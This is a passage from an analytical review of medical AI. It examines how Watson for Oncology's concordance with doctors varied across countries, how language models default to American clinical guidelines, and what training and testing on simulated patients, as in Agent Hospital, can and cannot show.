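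Choi and her co-authors describe S-1 as unknown to Watson, but that account seems incomplete. Only eight choices fell outside both green and orange, so at least 11 of the 19 S-1 cases must have counted as matches at the orange level. Either Watson listed S-1 or the researchers accepted something similar in its place. In those cases, a Korean doctor reading the full list would have found an acceptable treatment, although not at the top.

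The paper also describes the 11 patients in the third row as positive for HER2, a protein that some tumours make in excess, but only nine patients in the whole study were positive. It states that Watson and the team agreed more often when the cancer had spread or returned, but its figures show the reverse, with green matches for 6 of the 25 such patients and 21 of the other 40.

Insurance probably influenced more than the three cases in the table. South Korea's national insurer did not cover several of the combinations Watson recommended, so the team avoided recommending them. According to Scientific American, a poster at a 2017 breast cancer conference in South Korea reported that the insurer did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often.

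A change in insurance coverage can also turn acceptable advice into poor advice. Wu and colleagues describe a study of 656 Korean patients with bowel cancer. Before the insurer began paying for biologic drugs, which are usually antibodies, Watson's advice matched the doctors' choices in 64.2% of cases where the cancer had spread. Afterwards the doctors switched to the new drugs, but Watson continued to recommend the older chemotherapy. Agreement fell to 20.3%, although the patients' tumours were presumably much the same as before.

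Another study from Gil suggests that loading each country's guidelines and list of covered drugs into Watson would not have been enough. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) covered 69 patients with bowel cancer. The team's choice complied with the American NCCN guideline in 97.1% of cases, and Watson's advice did so in 88.4%. Yet Watson rated the team's choice green (recommended) in only 46.4% of cases.

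Watson and the doctors could both follow the guideline and still disagree, because the guideline often lists several regimens for the same patient. Watson tended to recommend older regimens, and it avoided oxaliplatin in patients over 70 because the drug can damage nerves. It also advised against chemotherapy for stage II patients whose tumours had the DNA repair fault, even if they had other risk factors. Kim and colleagues thought most clinicians might give such patients chemotherapy. Watson's advice on this point was closer to the Dutch guideline than to Korean practice.

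### China: matching a newer system to older patients

By 2020, Watson had served more than 70 Chinese medical institutions and over 10,000 patients, according to *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020). The study covered 165 patients with advanced lung cancer at Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing. In 121 cases (73.3%), the patient's actual treatment was one that Watson had marked green (recommended) or orange (for consideration).

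Two drugs accounted for most of the 44 mismatches. Eighteen patients had taken icotinib and ten had taken nedaplatin, which Watson did not offer because Chinese regulators had approved them but American regulators had not. When the researchers treated icotinib as equivalent to gefitinib and nedaplatin as equivalent to cisplatin, both of which were among Watson's options, the agreement rate rose to 90.3%. A short table of substitutes would therefore have fixed 28 of the 44 mismatches, provided that the drugs are interchangeable for these patients. An earlier Chinese study that Yao and colleagues cite reported a similar rise after localisation, from 65.8% to 93.2%.

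But only five of the 165 treatments (3%) were green. The hospital had treated these patients between September 2014 and March 2018, but the researchers used a May 2019 version of Watson. That version recommended immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack the tumour, for many patients whose doctors could not have prescribed it because China had not yet approved the drugs. It also recommended a newer targeted drug, osimertinib, where the Chinese doctors had used older ones. The low figure therefore reflects changes in treatment over time as well as differences between practice in Beijing and New York, and the study cannot separate the two.

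About 26% of the patients had tumours with an EGFR gene mutation that makes certain targeted drugs effective, compared with roughly 15% in Europe and America. This difference in patients is a covariate shift, but it does not necessarily lower agreement. In Chinese studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, Watson and the doctors agreed more often when the tumour had such a mutation.

Missing drugs sometimes accounted for only a minority of disagreements between Watson and doctors. In the largest Watson study in the review, which covered 1,977 Chinese patients with breast cancer, Watson and the doctors agreed in 56% of cases. The doctors attributed 48% of the disagreements to their own clinical judgement and 33% to advice from Watson that did not fit the NCCN guideline. In 11% the treatment was unavailable in China, and in 8% Watson did not include the treatment they had chosen. These are the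 doctors' own explanations, and a doctor might prefer to cite clinical judgement rather than admit to not knowing about a drug.

### How an Indian study reached 93%

Agreement was much higher in India. One study reported agreement of 96.4% for lung cancer, 92.7% for rectal cancer and 81.0% for colon cancer. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, in *Ethics of medical AI*, point out that IBM funded the study, which counted orange treatments as matches. The best-known Indian figure is 93%, from 638 breast cancer patients at Manipal Hospitals in Bangalore.

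In the first comparison, Watson and the hospital's doctors agreed in only 73% of cases. The rate rose to 93% after the doctors reconsidered only the cases where they had disagreed with Watson. They had a reasonable motive, because treatment had changed since their original decisions in 2014 to 2016. Still, Coiera trusted only the first comparison, in which the doctors' choice was green in just 46% of cases.

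Coiera also objected that the paper did not report how many orange treatments Watson listed. If ten treatments are plausible for a patient and Watson marks one green and four orange, a doctor who chooses among the ten at random will match Watson half the time. A list of two would be a much harder test. The study also left out four rare types of breast cancer that Watson had not been trained on.

With the two ways of counting side by side, the countries look more alike than their headline figures suggest.

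| Study | Cases | Green only | Green or orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach cancer, Gil Medical Center | 65 | 42% | 88% |
| Bowel cancer, Gil Medical Center | 69 | 46% | 87% |
| Breast cancer, Manipal Hospitals, first comparison | 638 | 46% | 73% |
| Lung cancer, Xuanwu Hospital | 165 | 3% | 73% |

The Danish figure of one third counts only complete agreement, so it is comparable to the figures in the "green only" column. Those are not much higher, except for the Beijing result, which has a gap of several years. The Danes may have had a similar experience with Watson to the hospitals that reported success, but been less willing to accept an orange match.

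### Thailand: a blinded comparison

All these studies use the local doctors' decision as the standard, even though doctors make mistakes too. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, Suwanvecho and colleagues tried to judge both the doctors' treatments and Watson's. They paired the treatments patients had received with Watson's green options, which gave 313 pairs for breast, lung, colon and rectal cancer. The two treatments were identical in 166 pairs. A panel of the hospital's oncologists rated both treatments in the other 147 without knowing which came from Watson.

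The panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 pairs and the hospital's in 47, including 28 pairs in which it rejected both. When both options were acceptable, it preferred Watson's in 18 pairs and the hospital's in 14. Watson's option counted as acceptable in 76% of the 313 pairs and the hospital's in 85%, but both figures are inflated because identical pairs counted as acceptable without review. Among the pairs it reviewed, the panel rejected 51% of Watson's options and 32% of the hospital's.

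The gap was wider for lung cancer than for breast cancer. The panel rejected 33 of the hospital's breast cancer treatments and 36 of Watson's. For lung cancer, it rejected 9 of the hospital's and 24 of Watson's. In one lung case, it considered Watson's chemotherapy too toxic for a 75-year-old. In another, it objected that bevacizumab would put the patient at risk of bleeding and cost more than the hospital's choice. In one breast cancer case, the hospital had given a woman with a large tumour only a hormone drug, and the panel thought she needed the chemotherapy that Watson recommended.

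This is the best designed of the comparisons outside the United States, but it has two limits, one that favors Watson and one that counts against it. The researchers included only cases for which Watson's options were available in Thailand, which excluded the problem seen with immunotherapy in Beijing, where Watson recommended drugs that doctors could not yet prescribe. A Thai doctor using Watson on every patient would probably have received more unusable advice. The panel also defined "acceptable" as complying with the hospital's own practices, which favored the hospital's doctors. A treatment that was standard in New York and just as effective could still be judged unacceptable. IBM funded the study and employed several of the researchers, although the results do little to promote Watson.

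An earlier study at the same hospital had reported 83% agreement, counting orange treatments. It attributed some of the disagreement to the doctors' preference for guidelines from outside the United States, especially for stomach cancer. Bumrungrad adapted its version of Watson by using Japanese guidelines for that disease and adding local treatments. Nan Chen, who managed the hospital's Watson programme, told STAT that the doctors then lost interest because they did not need a computer to repeat what they had just taught it.

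### Why agreement is not benefit

Chen's remark points to the basic weakness of concordance. When Watson recommends what the doctor would have done anyway, it doesn't change the patient's treatment. It can improve treatment only when it recommends a better option than the doctor's and the doctor adopts it. A concordance study counts every such case as a failure. It also counts a case as a success when Watson and the doctor make the same mistake.

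IBM saw more value in agreement. Its *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* compares the system to a second opinion, which cancer doctors often seek to confirm a decision. That reassurance is valuable only if the person giving the second opinion would have noticed a mistake. To find out whether Watson can detect mistakes, someone has to examine the cases where it and the doctors disagreed and establish which was right.

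S. P. Somashekhar, a doctor at Manipal, made a more practical argument for Watson, telling STAT that it did in seconds what took a board of 20 doctors a week, and that for every case the board discussed, there were five it had no time for. If Watson's recommendations matched the board's closely enough, the hospital could use them for those cases, and would benefit even if they were never better than the board's. But the hospital would need to know which cases Watson gets wrong, and an overall rate of agreement does not identify them.

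In a Chinese study of 235 patients with stomach cancer, those whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. Two Chinese studies of bowel cancer also found longer survival among patients whose treatment matched. Wu and her co-authors suspect confounding in at least one of these studies, because patients with advanced cancer were less likely to receive matching treatment and more likely to die early.

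An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 100 patients are fit and live for 30 months whatever treatment they receive, while 100 are frail and live for 12. Doctors give the standard treatment, which Watson also recommends, to 80 of the fit patients and 20 of the frail ones. The patients whose treatment matches Watson's advice then live for 26.4 months on average and the others for 15.6, although the treatment made no difference to how long anyone lived. The stomach cancer study still found an advantage after adjustment, but researchers can adjust only for recorded differences, such as the stage of the cancer, and not for frailty that a doctor noticed but nobody recorded.

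A randomised trial would have dealt with this, but all 26 Watson studies in the review were retrospective or observational. Regulators in the United States and South Korea did not require IBM to run a trial before selling the system. Andrew Norden, IBM's former deputy health chief, told STAT that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either, since their value was obvious. That comparison depends on Watson's advice being clearly better than the alternative, but the panel at Bumrungrad rejected Watson's advice more often than it rejected the treatments the hospital's doctors had chosen without Watson.

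There is a little evidence on whether Watson changed doctors' decisions. In a study that Suwanvecho and colleagues cite, doctors who saw its advice changed their decisions in 5% of high-risk breast cancer cases. Wu and colleagues describe an American study of 88 breast cancer cases in which the effect depended on expertise. Breast cancer specialists agreed with Watson 80.8% of the time whether or not they saw its advice. Doctors new to breast cancer agreed 62.5% of the time without it and 87.9% with it. This influence is good for patients when the advice is sound, but the doctors most likely to follow Watson were also the least able to spot a bad recommendation.

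### A hospital with no cancer specialists

The extreme case was UB Songdo Hospital in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia, which employed no cancer specialists. Chen told STAT that its doctors used Bumrungrad's modified version of Watson and followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. He said that patients who would otherwise have seen a generalist with little or no cancer training were receiving top-level expertise.

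Chen's company owned most of the hospital, and he gave no figures on how the patients fared. The doctors' near-perfect agreement with Watson is also no evidence that its advice was good, because they were copying it. Jensen's colleagues in Copenhagen could recognise and discard a dangerous drug suggestion, but a doctor in Ulaanbaatar with no training in cancer would have been much less likely to do so.

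Still, the Mongolian hospital had a stronger case for using Watson than the Danish one. Patients in Copenhagen already had specialists who knew the national guideline, whereas the alternative in Ulaanbaatar was a generalist's best guess, which Watson could improve on even if it was wrong quite often. Several Danish doctors thought the system might suit hospitals with less expertise than theirs. Coiera considered this premature, since nobody had measured how Watson's advice affected doctors' decisions or their patients' health. There seems to be no published study of how often generalists chose an unacceptable treatment with and without Watson, as judged by specialists who knew which drugs were available in Mongolia.

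Jeng-Fong Chiou of the Taipei Cancer Center expected Watson's advice to be useful because Taiwanese doctors used the same guidelines as Americans. But doctors in Taiwan often gave lower doses to limit side effects, so his oncologists would have to adjust Watson's recommendations.

### The end of the product

IBM had discontinued Watson for Oncology by 2021, before anyone could settle these questions. Sales had been harder than IBM hoped for some time, and in 2017 the financial firm Jefferies had reported that potential clients were backing away from Watson products in general because of the consulting costs. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health, the division behind the product, to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed the business Merative later that year.

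## Language models and conflicting national guidelines

After IBM gave up on Watson for Oncology, interest moved to large language models. These programs, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever a user types. Unlike Watson, which was trained on cases written by Memorial Sloan Kettering, they don't learn the habits of a single hospital. But they could still favour one country's practice if most of the medical text they learned from reflects it.

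In *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) asked three language models about brain and spine imaging for 30 invented patients. The models were o3 from OpenAI (United States), Mistral Large from Mistral AI (France) and DeepSeek R1 from DeepSeek (China). For every patient, an American guideline conflicted with one from France, Britain, Canada or a European society.

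### Building a vignette around a conflict

Two neuroradiologists in Lille searched hospital cases for situations covered by formal recommendations. They kept those where an American society and a non-American one disagreed about whether to scan, which scan to use, when to do it or which technical settings to choose. For each disagreement, they invented a patient with enough detail to judge which imaging was appropriate, making each vignette a deliberate example of concept shift.

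In stroke care, for example, American protocols start with a CT scan, which quickly rules out bleeding so that doctors can give a clot-dissolving drug. French protocols favour an early MRI scan, which reveals more about the cause and the likely outcome. A vignette built on this conflict might describe a 70-year-old man who arrives at hospital with a weak right arm and slurred speech that began an hour ago. Both scanners are available, and the vignette doesn't name a country. If a model answers "CT", its answer matches the American guideline, while "MRI" matches the French one and any other answer matches neither.

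The researchers first gave the models only the description of the patient. They then added a question and an instruction to follow a named guideline, once the American one and once the other. For the man with the weak arm, the correct answer would be a CT scan under one guideline and an MRI under the other. With 30 patients and two guidelines each, every model got 60 questions. A model that ignored the instruction and always gave the American answer would get 50% right.

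Vignettes like these cover only cases where guidelines disagree, so they don't measure how often a model would depart from local rules in ordinary practice. An Irish study gives some idea of that for one decision, whether to do a CT scan before a lumbar puncture (taking fluid from the lower spine) in suspected meningitis. *CT Brain Prior to Lumbar Puncture in Patients with Suspected Meningitis* (Dempsey, O'Herlihy and Gibney, 2023) reviewed 196 patients who had been scanned at a Dublin hospital. The American guideline called for 65 of the scans, the European one for 28 and the British one for 19. At least 46 patients therefore needed a scan under the American guideline but not the British one, although the two gave the same result for most of the 196. Needless scans can delay diagnosis, and the Dublin team concluded that the guidelines calling for more scans brought no additional clinical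 benefit.

### The American answer by default

When the prompt named no guideline, each of the three models gave the American answer for 27 of the 30 patients. That number fell only slightly when the questions were in French, to 26 for o3, 25 for DeepSeek R1 and 24 for Mistral Large. Repeating the questions a day later gave consistent results.

The developer's country made no visible difference either. The French model favored American guidelines as much as the others did. The result for DeepSeek is less informative because the test included no Chinese guidelines. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) did include them, and scored models on whether they gave correct guideline titles. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat DeepSeek R1 and a model from Alibaba's Qwen series for most regions, but not for mainland China. A model's origin may therefore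 matter when its developers have trained it on plenty of local material.

Naming the guideline helped little. Overall, the three models answered between 55% and 58% of the 60 questions correctly, only slightly better than the 50% they would have scored by ignoring the instruction. The first column of figures in this table shows why. The other two columns show the results when the team let the models search the web or attached the full guideline as a PDF.

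| Model and guideline | Correct out of 30, guideline named | With web search | With full guideline attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, American | 23 | 27 | 30 |
| o3, non-American | 11 | 24 | 27 |
| Mistral Large, American | 24 | 25 | 28 |
| Mistral Large, non-American | 9 | 19 | 24 |
| DeepSeek R1, American | 26 | 24 | 28 |
| DeepSeek R1, non-American | 9 | 15 | 26 |

When told to use the American guideline, o3 gave the American answer for only 23 patients, compared with 27 when nobody asked for that answer. The difference could be chance, but it suggests that the model was giving the usual answer to that kind of question rather than working from the text of a particular guideline.

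An answer that follows American guidelines may be medically sound but still cause problems in a French hospital, where the wrong scan can disrupt a stroke service that staff have organised around MRI. Bazerbachi and colleagues also point out that French malpractice law judges doctors by what a reasonable clinician working in France would do.

### How training text produces a default country

When a question doesn't mention a place, we can describe the answer of a model trained on text as a weighted average over the places the question might come from:

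P(answer | question) = sum over countries of P(country | question) × P(answer | question, country)

This description simplifies what the training encourages, and the model does not actually perform the calculation. Suppose 70% of the relevant text reflects American practice and recommends CT, while 30% reflects French practice and recommends MRI. If the model is not told which country the man with the weak arm is in, it gives CT a probability of 70%. A model that always gives its most likely answer will then recommend CT every time, so a moderate majority in the training text can lead to nearly uniform recommendations.

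Developers keep their training data secret, so the evidence that American text dominates it is indirect. Bazerbachi and colleagues cite an estimate that 93% of the text used to train an earlier GPT model was in English. They also cite a study of 77 lung cancer guidelines, in which American research received 30.6% of the citations and no other country's research reached 15%, even in that country's own guidelines. They suspect that paid raters of models' answers add to the imbalance, since many judge by American standards. The predominance of English can't fully explain the imbalance, because British and Canadian societies also publish in English.

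The same default appears outside medicine. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers depend on the country. The most common form of American bias was to give the correct local answer and then add American norms that nobody had asked about. This happened in 17.5% of responses on average.

The language of a question should change the first factor in the formula, since a question in Japanese probably comes from Japan. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) found such an effect with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The patient was a 38-year-old with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, and the model had to choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Wong ran each version of the prompt 30 times. The model chose the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic, 20% in Chinese, 13% in Spanish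 and never in Hindi or Japanese, yet it rated the symptoms about equally severe in all six languages. Translating the Japanese prompt into English raised the rate to 37%, so a failure to understand the symptoms was probably not the cause.

Stating the patient's location had a larger effect. When Wong added a sentence to the English prompt placing the patient in Tokyo, the rate fell from 30% to 7%. When the sentence placed the patient in Mumbai, it fell to zero. Placing the patient in the United States raised the rate from 20% to 97% for the Chinese prompt and from zero to 47% for the Japanese prompt.

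Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's habits. This fits the direction of the changes, but it can't be the full explanation. Even when the prompt placed the patient in the United States, the rates ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese. They should have been about the same in all six languages if language mattered only as a clue to the country. The experiment also used a single set of symptoms and had no correct answer to compare with, so it shows that the advice varies but not which advice is right.

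It is unclear why language mattered here but hardly at all in the French test. Perhaps everyday writing in a language often shows where people go when they are ill, whereas medical writing in French often discusses American guidelines. The two studies also used different models.

### Not knowing a guideline and not applying it

Naming the country or the guideline can correct only the first factor in the formula. If the model learned too little about French stroke care, the second factor is also wrong, and the model may recommend CT even when the prompt makes clear that the patient is French.

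A model may therefore be unable to state what a local guideline recommends, or it may state the recommendation correctly but still give a patient different advice. These failures call for different remedies, and a tester could tell them apart with three questions. In the stroke example, the tester would first ask which scan the French guideline recommends for a suspected stroke, without mentioning a patient. The tester would then describe the man with the weak arm and ask for advice under that guideline, and finally repeat this second question with the guideline attached.

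If the model gets the first two questions wrong and the third right, it lacked the knowledge. If it gets the first right and the second wrong, it had the knowledge but didn't apply it. If it gets the third wrong, it can't apply the rule reliably even with the text in the prompt.

Bazerbachi and colleagues asked the second and third questions but not the first. Attaching the guideline raised the number of correct non-American answers from 9–11 to 24–27. This removed most of the failures, which suggests that missing knowledge was the main problem. But attaching the text also helps a model that learned the rule in training and failed to recall it, and the team could have ruled that out only by asking the first question. The comparison is also weaker because they ran the basic tests through the companies' programming interfaces and the tests with web search and PDFs on the companies' public chat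 websites, where other settings may have differed.

Some separate evidence suggests that models' knowledge of guidelines is patchy. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, no model gave the right title more than 60% of the time for any country, region or international organisation. A model could have learned a rule without learning the title of the document it comes from, so these scores probably understate what the models know.

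### Tests of models from 2026

The three main models in the neuroradiology study date from late 2024 and early 2025. The team later added MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model that Google released in January 2026. In English, MedGemma gave the American answer for 19 patients, the non-American answer for none and an answer that fitted neither guideline for the other 11. When told to use a non-American guideline, it was right once in 30 attempts. It has only 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek R1, so its result is weak evidence about larger models from the same year.

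A much bigger test comes from Google. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) used BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work with separate American and International editions. They had a Gemini model find the differences between the editions on 82 topics and write 731 pairs of vignettes about them. They then tested seven models from the smaller, cheaper Gemini lines, up to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

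One vignette describes a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of heart disease or stroke over the next ten years. American guidelines recommend a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. The International edition follows Britain's NICE, which recommends routinely offering statins only when that ten-year risk is at least 10%. She should therefore start the drug under the American edition but not under the International one.

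The models did worse on the International versions, by 11.1 percentage points on average, even though every prompt stated the region. The experiment therefore can't show how much worse they would have done without that information. The researchers noticed that a model might mention the British emergency number or the British name for a drip fluid while applying criteria more typical of the United States. Such advice could be harder for a British doctor to catch than advice that is American throughout.

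Gemini models wrote the vignettes and graded the answers. Doctors' ratings matched the grader's on 89% of a separate set of 200 cases, but nobody had compared the two on the regional pairs. There seems to be no published test of any company's largest 2026 models on conflicting national guidelines.

### Contextual errors

*One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025), from Marinka Zitnik's group at Harvard, proposes a more general account of such mistakes. It uses the term "contextual error" for an output that looks appropriate but is wrong because the model missed or misunderstood something about the patient or the setting. *Nature Medicine* published a later version in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*.

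The idea covers more than national guidelines. In one of the group's examples, a patient goes to the emergency department with severe symptoms but never followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. The obvious advice, a reminder to make the appointment, is useless if the patient lives far from the clinic and has no transport or childcare. Recommending CT in a French hospital that has built its stroke service around MRI is the same kind of error, with the health system as the missing context.

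Li and colleagues want models to be capable of "context switching", which means adjusting their reasoning to the setting during use, without retraining. They propose changes to data collection, model design and evaluation. Developers should work with local experts to collect records and guidelines that show how care differs between places and why. Models should be designed to detect what differs in a new setting and adapt to it, for example by changing the dosing schedule when patients can't easily return for follow-up. Testers should measure how well a model adapts from one setting to another, including whether it follows local guidelines and whether local people trust its advice.

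The paper reports no experiments, so it is hard to say how well its proposals would work. The proposal for evaluation is the easiest to act on, and the paired vignettes from BMJ Best Practice are already an example. Testers would have to stop assuming that a question has the same correct answer everywhere. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) notes that different answers in two languages can each rest on credible evidence. A test that rewards a model for giving the same answer in every language would penalise it for following local rules.

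The proposal about model design fits the neuroradiology results less well. Li and colleagues describe context switching as the flexible use of knowledge a model already has. That would help a model that has learned the French stroke guideline but doesn't apply it. If the larger problem is that the model never learned the guideline, context switching won't help, and someone has to give the model the text.

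### Is it enough to supply the local guideline?

A hospital can put the guideline's text in the prompt, as the Lille team did, or use retrieval, in which software searches a library of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt. Both methods are much cheaper than retraining a model, and the hospital can replace a guideline as soon as a new edition appears.

The measured gains were large, but the models still made errors. In the neuroradiology study, with the guideline attached, the models answered between 80% and 90% of the non-American questions correctly. According to the abstract, this restored accuracy to above 90% for all models, but the results give overall figures of 95% for o3, 90% for DeepSeek R1 and 87% for Mistral Large. The Gemini models improved less. The table shows the average share of their answers that followed the edition for the stated region. The figures in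 the first two rows are calculated from the averages and differences that Bergamaschi and colleagues report.

| What the model received | American version | International version |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and region | 69% | 58% |
| Patient, region and web search | 69% | 62% |
| Patient, region and the right edition | 82% | 77% |

Web search helped less than supplying the guideline text, partly because a search can return American or outdated pages. Supplying the wrong region's edition made the answers considerably worse than supplying nothing, which shows that the models follow the text they receive. A hospital that loads the wrong guideline or forgets to replace an old one could therefore be worse off than if it had loaded none.

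The length of the guideline text also affects the quality of the advice. On a separate set of 3,200 vignettes based on the American edition, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave acceptable advice in 92.4% of cases with the full article on the condition and in 96.2% with only the relevant section. A full article covers many kinds of patient, and the model sometimes applies a rule meant for a different kind. In one example, a patient with a trapped nerve in the lower back had a weak foot, which called for an immediate MRI scan. The model usually ordered the scan when given only the relevant section, but with the full article it usually postponed or declined the scan because it misapplied the rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks.

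Cutting a guideline down to the right section requires knowing which guideline and section the patient needs. When Bergamaschi and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash choose up to five articles by title, it included the right one for 97% of treatment questions, where the condition was usually known, but for only 56% of diagnostic questions. A doctor who already has a diagnosis can attach the right document, but retrieval is much less dependable for a patient with unexplained symptoms.

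Small models, which a hospital might prefer because it can run them on its own computers, may not use the text they are given even when it is correct. *HealthContradict* tested two models with about 8 billion parameters on health questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 failed to correct its wrong answers in 66.5% of cases despite receiving correct information, compared with 38.3% for Meditron3, a version of the same model with extra medical training. Misleading information turned right answers into wrong ones in 58.7% of cases for Llama and 31.9% for Meditron3. Medical training seems to have helped here, but it does not guarantee good results, as MedGemma's poor performance in the neuroradiology study shows.

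Following the local guideline or agreeing with local doctors doesn't ensure that the patient benefits. Bazerbachi and colleagues acknowledge that an American recommendation could sometimes produce a better result than the local one. They also mention a language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics that seems to have reduced diagnostic errors without strictly following local guidelines.

Retrieval also requires that a suitable guideline exist. Both editions of BMJ Best Practice mainly reflect medicine in rich countries, and the International edition draws heavily on British and European sources. Li and colleagues warn that good documents for retrieval are hardest to find for poor regions and for speakers of less common languages. If a clinic attaches a British guideline because it has no national one, the model may follow that guideline faithfully and still recommend tests the clinic doesn't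 have.

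## Language models trained or tested on simulated patients

A language model given the right guideline still has no practice with patients. Developers can't let an untested system practise on real people, so several teams have used language models to invent patients. A language model can write tens of thousands of cases, far more than doctors wrote by hand to train Watson for Oncology.

The main example is Agent Hospital, a simulated hospital from Tsinghua University in Beijing in which language models play all the patients, nurses and doctors (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024). Each character is an agent, meaning a language model with a role, a memory and a set of actions it can take.

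### How the simulated doctors learn

The program starts with a disease, such as shingles. A language model then uses medical reference text to invent a patient with that disease. Shingles is more common after 50, so the model might make the patient a 55-year-old man. It adds a medical history, then symptoms (red, painful, blistered skin), then test results. Another agent checks that the finished patient's details match the reference text.

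The doctor agent receives the man's details, history and symptoms, but not his disease. It chooses a test, gets the result and makes a diagnosis, normally from a list of the department's diseases. Agent Hospital has 339 diseases in 21 clinical departments, so the list has about 16 entries on average. The program generated the case from a known disease, so nobody has to label it.

If the diagnosis is right, the program stores the case in the doctor agent's library. If it is wrong, the agent receives the correct answer and writes a short rule to avoid repeating the mistake, for example that people over 50 are more likely to have shingles. The program keeps the rule only if it leads to correct answers in further tests. When the next patient arrives, the program retrieves similar cases and relevant rules and adds them to the prompt.

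The underlying language model never changes. The agent stores everything it learns as text, which a human doctor could read and correct. Corrections would be useful because some of the stored rules seem to do harm. In the cardiology department, accuracy dropped markedly between the 12,000th and 14,000th patient, and the researchers suspect the agent had stored unhelpful lessons.

The paper compares this method to AlphaGo Zero, the program that became better than any human at Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero's simulated games followed the same rules as real ones, so the skills it learned carried over. Agent Hospital instead relies on a language model's approximation of how diseases behave, so a doctor agent can become excellent at diagnosing simulated patients while learning the approximation's mistakes.

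### Results on simulated patients

The researchers had each department's doctor agent treat 20,000 simulated patients, then tested it on 200 new ones. Across all departments, the share of correct test choices rose from 66.1% to 98.8%, and the share of correct diagnoses from 77.0% to 95.3%. The biggest change was in psychiatry, where correct test choices rose from 23.5% to 99.5%. Part of that increase may come from the agent learning which test the simulator counts as correct, since psychiatric diagnosis seldom depends on a particular test.

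The 200 test patients were new, but the same program had invented them. With 20,000 patients and about 16 diseases per department, an agent sees roughly 1,250 patients with each disease, so its library will nearly always contain a close match for a test patient. Real patients vary more. Shingles, for example, can hurt for days before any rash appears. If the program gives every shingles patient a rash, the agent will never encounter the early form, and its test score won't drop because the test patients all have rashes too. The agent that checks patients against the reference text could make this worse by removing unusual cases.

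Gains also depend on the simulation. *OpenHospital* (2026) describes a similar simulated hospital in which diagnostic accuracy rose only from 48.1% to 57.3% over 22 batches of training. The share of treatment plans that matched the reference answer rose even less, from 58.5% to 61.5%.

Agent Hospital also used Chinese sources to create its simulated patients. The researchers took disease descriptions from Baidu's online health encyclopedia and part of their list of common diseases from DXY, another Chinese medical website. The encyclopedia's treatments for moderate COVID-19 include azvudine, an antiviral that Chinese regulators approved in 2022. An agent that learned to prescribe it would give useless advice in a country where pharmacies don't stock it.

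Li and colleagues point out that they can set the age, sex, country and diseases of the simulated patients. This could help with covariate shift and prevalence shift. Addressing concept shift would require another country's treatment rules, and addressing recording shift would require records as incomplete and contradictory as a real hospital's.

### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

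A more informative test is to train a model on synthetic patients and measure its errors on real ones. Researchers first set aside some real patients for testing. They train one model on synthetic patients, another on the remaining real patients and a third on a mixture, then test all three on the patients they set aside. The model trained on real patients is the standard of comparison. If the model trained on synthetic patients gets 80% right, the synthetic patients were nearly as good as real ones if the model trained on real patients gets 82%, but not if it gets 95%.

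The program that generates synthetic patients must not be trained on the test patients, or it may reproduce them. If a hospital in another country wants to use the model, the test patients should come from that country, because a model trained on synthetic patients based on American records could pass a test on American patients and still fail in Pakistan or Kenya.

Agent Hospital did something similar with exam questions instead of patients, using MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing exam. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with four OpenAI models. Medprompt is an older method that puts worked examples from real exam questions into the prompt.

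| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 58.3 | 78.2 | 88.2 | 95.1 |
| Medprompt (real questions) | 73.8 | 89.5 | 91.5 | 95.4 |
| Agent Hospital (synthetic material) | 74.3 | 89.7 | 92.2 | 96.2 |
| Agent Hospital plus real questions | 76.8 | 91.2 | 92.8 | 96.2 |

The synthetic material did better than the real questions, and mixing the two was usually best, but the differences were small. With GPT-4o, Agent Hospital answered nine more of the 1,273 questions correctly than Medprompt, and the two methods differ in more than their examples. The benefit over the model alone also shrinks as models improve, from 16 percentage points with GPT-3.5 to one with o1-preview, so a 2026 model might gain nothing.

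It is also unclear how much the simulated patients contributed. The doctor agents' case library contained both these patients and multiple-choice questions, in the same format as the exam, that a language model had written from medical documents. The researchers tested the effects of removing the library and of removing the rules, but removing the library removed both the patients and the questions, so the tests can't separate their effects.

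Each exam question is itself a vignette, with a tidy history and one correct option, although the paper calls the exam a real-world evaluation. The result shows that practice on one kind of written case can help with another. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey of such systems, states that success in simulated cases does not establish clinical validity.

### AMIE, from patient actors to patients

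Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language model that interviews patients by text chat, has come closer to providing that kind of evidence. Google trained it partly on real medical conversations and partly on simulated ones, in which one copy of the model played the doctor, another played the patient and a third criticised the doctor. Google then retrained the model itself on the improved conversations, whereas Agent Hospital did not retrain its model.

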